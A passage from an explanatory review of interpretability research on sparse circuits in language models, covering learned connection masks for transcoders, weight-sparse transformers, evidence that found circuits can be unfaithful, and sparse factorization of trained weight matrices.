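The choice of λ adds further uncertainty. For each layer, the researchers tried 12 non-zero values and reported the one with the best score on the benchmark itself. This favours Jacobian SAEs, since chance differences between training runs can make one of the 12 look good. But even the smallest value made the first layer's score much worse, so a smaller one might have done better there.

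### Other ways to cut

The number of connections a circuit needs also depends on what replaces the missing inputs. SCALAR sets them to zero, which may put the model in a state that never occurs in practice. *Proof of Concept Debugger for a Small LLM*, a forum post about a Shakespeare model of the same size and design, compares zeroing with *cluster resampling*, which gives removed features the values they had on tokens in the training text where the remaining features have similar activations.

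In the post's example, a circuit needed 59 features when the removed features were set to zero, but only 20 with cluster resampling, at about the same divergence from the original output. Cluster resampling can drop a feature whose value the others already imply. It might also lower the number of connections needed in SCALAR and change which kind of SAE does best.

Even a small circuit can be hard to understand. *Not Explaining GPT-2 Small Forward Passes*, another forum post, describes an attempt to explain five of GPT-2 small's predictions by tracing the strongest connections between SAE features. The most influential feature at the end of the circuit matched the model's top prediction in only two of the five cases. In those two, the model predicted a closing parenthesis and the word "question", but the strongest connections came from features that had no clear meaning or responded to casual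 exclamations, which didn't help explain either prediction.

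## Training fixed, sparse connections

Fillingham and colleagues cut connections between already trained SAEs, so the features could not adapt to having fewer connections. In *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a forum post from June 2025, Jacob Drori instead trained the features and their connections together. His method connects two features either on every input or on none.

### A mask over the virtual weights

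Drori trains two dictionaries for each layer of the model. One is a CLT for the MLP outputs, and the other is an SAE that reconstructs the output of the attention layer. If these dictionaries were perfect, everything that the layers add to the residual stream would be a sum of decoder vectors. A later feature's score would then be a sum of virtual weights multiplied by activations. Drori adds a *mask* M, which is 1 for a connection that stays and 0 for one that goes. Leaving out biases and the token embeddings,

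score of t = sum over all earlier features s of M(s → t) × V(s → t) × activation of s

Each mask entry has its own trainable number. A sigmoid function turns this number into a value between 0 and 1, and the connection is on if the value is above 0.5. Training adjusts numbers by following slopes, but an on/off switch has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which gives training no way to adjust the number. The *straight-through estimator* therefore calculates the features with the on/off value but adjusts the number with the slope of the sigmoid. For example, if the number is −0.2, the sigmoid gives 0.45 and the connection is off. If a stronger connection would lower the loss, training raises the number, and the connection switches on when the number passes 0. This means training can restore a connection that it cut earlier.

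### Two passes and four loss terms

Every training step runs the dictionaries twice. In the ordinary pass, each dictionary reads the model's real activations. In the masked pass, each feature receives only what its connected earlier features supply, and those features get their own inputs in the same way. Training minimizes

loss = ordinary reconstruction error + masked reconstruction error + 0.2 × faithfulness term + α × mask penalty

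The masked reconstruction error and the mask penalty together favour a small set of connections that still reproduces the model's activations. A larger α leaves fewer connections.

The other two terms help train the masked pass correctly. Early in training, errors in the first layers of the masked pass would corrupt the inputs to all later layers, so the ordinary pass gives each dictionary a cleaner signal to learn from. The masked pass could also learn to produce the right activations through a different mechanism from the original model's. The faithfulness term discourages this by tying the masked pass to the ordinary pass, which has less room to deviate because each dictionary reads real activations and has only one hidden layer.

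This protection is incomplete. Lange and colleagues showed that a CLT can skip steps even when it reads real activations. The mask penalty might encourage more skipping, since it penalizes one direct connection less than a chain of two. But it could discourage skipping where many features share an intermediate step, because routing them through one feature takes fewer connections.

### What the masked pass borrows

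Drori includes attention by putting each head's OV matrix inside the virtual weight, as Dunefsky and colleagues did. This covers some of the effects between tokens that Ameisen and colleagues' global weights left out. The mask and the virtual weights are the same for every input, but the attention weights and normalization scales come from running the original model. The masked pass therefore can't explain why a head attends to a particular token.

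Drori also leaves the token embeddings unmasked, so every feature receives a direct contribution from them. The connection counts below don't include this contribution, so a feature with 20 connections could still depend on all 512 dimensions of the embedding.

### Fixed and token-by-token sparsity

A sparse Jacobian allows the strong connections to change from token to token, while a mask does not. Suppose two early features, A and B, can affect a later feature T, with no attention or normalization in between. The table gives the derivative of T's score on two tokens.

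| Method | A, token 1 | B, token 1 | A, token 2 | B, token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Jacobian | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Fixed mask that cuts B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

With either method, T has one strong connection on each token, but it is the same connection on both tokens only with the mask. With the mask, changing B can't affect T directly.

This makes the mask more restrictive. If the original model switches between A and B, a mask that keeps both connections gives them fixed strengths on both tokens, so the dictionaries would need extra features to reproduce the switching. The exact zeros also exist only in the replacement. If B has a small effect on T in the original model, the mask removes it, and the missing effect appears as reconstruction error.

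A learned mask has an advantage over TWERA, which does not count the effect of a feature that keeps another inactive. Cutting such a connection in the masked pass would let the suppressed feature become active at the wrong time and make the reconstruction worse, so training favors keeping it.

### Results on Pythia-70M

Drori tested the method on Pythia-70M, with 4,096 features per dictionary, 16 of them active on each token, and 200 million tokens of training text. Six values of α produced different numbers of connections. The reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, but it remained high and levelled off above the error of ordinary dictionaries. Even with every connection on, the masked pass leaves out each dictionary's reconstruction error, so later layers receive slightly wrong inputs and add errors of their own.

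Many features also died, meaning they were active on none of about a million test tokens. About as many died in the ordinary pass as in dictionaries trained in the standard way, so the mask probably didn't cause much of the problem, but more died in the masked pass. Dead features make the results hard to interpret, because a dictionary with few working features will reconstruct badly however well its connections are chosen.

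Drori examined twelve features from the run with a median of about 100 connections per working feature, taking the first three working features from each of four dictionaries to avoid cherry-picking. Many of the connections made rough sense. For example, a feature for biographies, especially the parts about education, had inputs that traced back to features for words such as "university" and "faculty". Other connections were less convincing, such as a strong input to a feature for two or three of an object, as in "three apples", from a feature for "multi-", "double-" and "twin-". One of the twelve features had no discernible pattern.

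Drori doubted that these connections were more informative than the largest virtual weights between standard SAEs, but had not checked. This is the most important missing comparison, since the masks are only worth training if they improve on a method that needs no extra training. There is some reason to expect an improvement, because Turner and colleagues found that the size of a virtual weight is a poor guide to its usefulness. But Drori expected clear gains only for features with fewer than about 20 connections.

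### Feature splitting

One feature in the third attention layer is active on capitalized words that follow "of". It is connected to 169 earlier features, about 1% of the possible ones, and most of these are features for "of" in different contexts. The attention layer presumably needs only one signal, that the previous word was "of", but the dictionaries split this signal into many specific features.

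Such splitting adds connections to the circuit, as with the panic features described earlier. *Matryoshka SAEs*, which learn broad features alongside specific ones, reduce the problem.

They may not remove it. Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, argues that a model can use a broad direction, such as one for animals, and a specific one, such as one for elephants, for different purposes. A dictionary should then contain both, but the elephant direction already includes what elephants share with other animals, so the reconstruction counts the shared part twice when both features are active. Ameisen and colleagues handle splitting by grouping similar features by hand, which makes graphs easier to read but does not change the connections.

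### Memory

A mask needs one entry for every pair of features. With 4,096 features in each dictionary, one mask has about 17 million entries. The twelve dictionaries for Pythia-70M form around 60 pairs, so the masks have at least a billion entries, while the model itself has 70 million parameters. Doubling the width of the dictionaries would quadruple the number of entries.

Drori suggests training without masks at first, then using coactivation to choose perhaps 1,000 candidate connections for each feature. This would save a lot of memory but, like TWERA, it would tend to miss inhibitory connections.

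In a comment on the post, Drori proposes calculating only the virtual weights that matter on each token. With 16 active features in each of two dictionaries, that is 256 weights instead of 17 million. The ordinary pass would then determine which later features can be active in the masked pass. Considering the 1,600 later features with the highest scores would widen the set that could be active, but would require 25,600 weights per token.

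### Training the model with sparse weights

A replacement model may differ from the model it replaces. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training the language model itself to have mostly zero weights. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The connections are the model's own weights, so no dictionary is needed.

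The researchers trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They learned a mask over neurons and other small components, using much the same straight-through trick as Drori, and fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary text.

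The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including those nine, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that one could find this circuit without any examples of the task.

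The researchers are less optimistic about a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and components that the simplified description omits have another 1,217. But understanding the circuit helped the researchers predict mistakes. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the model failed to close long nested lists correctly, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistake.

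Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues say that such models will probably never match the best dense ones. They also found it difficult to scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping their circuits interpretable. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as a challenge.

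To learn about existing models, the researchers trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between its activations and those of a dense model before every attention and MLP layer. One loss term makes the translations accurate. Two others penalize changes to the dense model's predictions when computation switches from one model to the other partway through. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for double quotes to its value for single quotes and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models share some usable signals, but not that the dense model computes them in the same way.

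### Small circuits that the model does not use

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on children's stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori also found several signs that the circuits didn't match what the models were doing.

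The search for circuits succeeded on a nonsense task, which was to predict "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same phrase with a female name. A circuit of about 30 components reached more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten components for predicting "he" or "she". The model had never learned the nonsense task, so the search must have built this circuit from components that normally do other things.

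Components also changed roles between the full model and the circuit. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the circuit. An attention head attended mainly to the name in the full model, but in the circuit it attended equally to every token and still gave the right answer.

The clearest evidence comes from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had different genders. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second name's gender. The full model was right on 81% of sentences whose two names had the same gender, so it must usually rely on the first name. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that met the target, but many of these circuits almost always chose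 the wrong pronoun when both names had the same gender.

Drori blames the search method for these results and says they have little bearing on weight-sparse training itself. Drori also set the removed components to zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. The original study had some evidence that its circuits were faithful, since removing them from the full model severely damaged performance. This shows that the components matter, but not that they do the same thing in the circuit as in the full model.

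Normalization explains part of the problem. Removing most components makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalization amplifies whatever is left, and a few weak contributions can determine the answer. When Drori held the normalization scales at their original values, the circuits became much larger. Holding the scales fixed improved the results on same-gender sentences in one model but made them worse in another. A commenter on the post suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which removed components to restore.

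Drori's masked transcoders are probably less prone to this kind of error. Their masks have to reproduce activations throughout the model on ordinary text, whereas a circuit search only has to get one answer right on a narrow set of prompts.

### Reading single weights

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests sparse weights without searching for circuits. The researchers removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%, and the rule still worked on new text.

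| Model | Non-zero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to understand across all of a model's usual text. At least 85% of the non-zero weights still failed, though some may have failed only because the rules were limited to simple patterns of nearby tokens. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it does, and the researchers had to run the model many times to find them.

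### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Retraining may not be necessary to get sparse weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix of a trained model by the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from some input coordinates and writes to some output coordinates. The method fits A and B to reproduce the matrix's output on a small sample of text. A variant uses only the weights but preserves the model's predictions less well when the matrices are very sparse.

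A few thousand tokens were enough to approximate one matrix in GPT-2 small well, while a transcoder needed about a million. When the two replacements preserved the model's predictions equally well, circuits made of the new units needed fewer connections on all four tasks tested. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced one matrix in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters.

However, the comparison favours the new units because it counts every non-zero entry in the vectors a unit reads and writes with. Transcoder features have dense vectors, so each one adds thousands of connections to the count. These connections are to individual coordinates, not to other features, and a transcoder circuit could have more of them and still be easier to understand. The sparse version of the GPT-2 matrix also has more than a million non-zero entries.

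Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. After some fine-tuning, the factorized model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained with sparse weights from the start. Both models had about 27 million non-zero weights, and the factorization method used less than 1% as much text. On two tasks, the two models' circuits were similar in size. On the other two, removing the circuit barely hurt the sparsely trained model or even helped it, but did hurt the factorized model.

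This means factorization can produce a moderately sparse model with much less compute. But about a third of the weights remained, far more than the one in 1,000 in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, so the result doesn't show that factorization can produce circuits as simple as theirs. A different text sample, starting point or level of sparsity can also give different units, and therefore a different circuit for the same behaviour.
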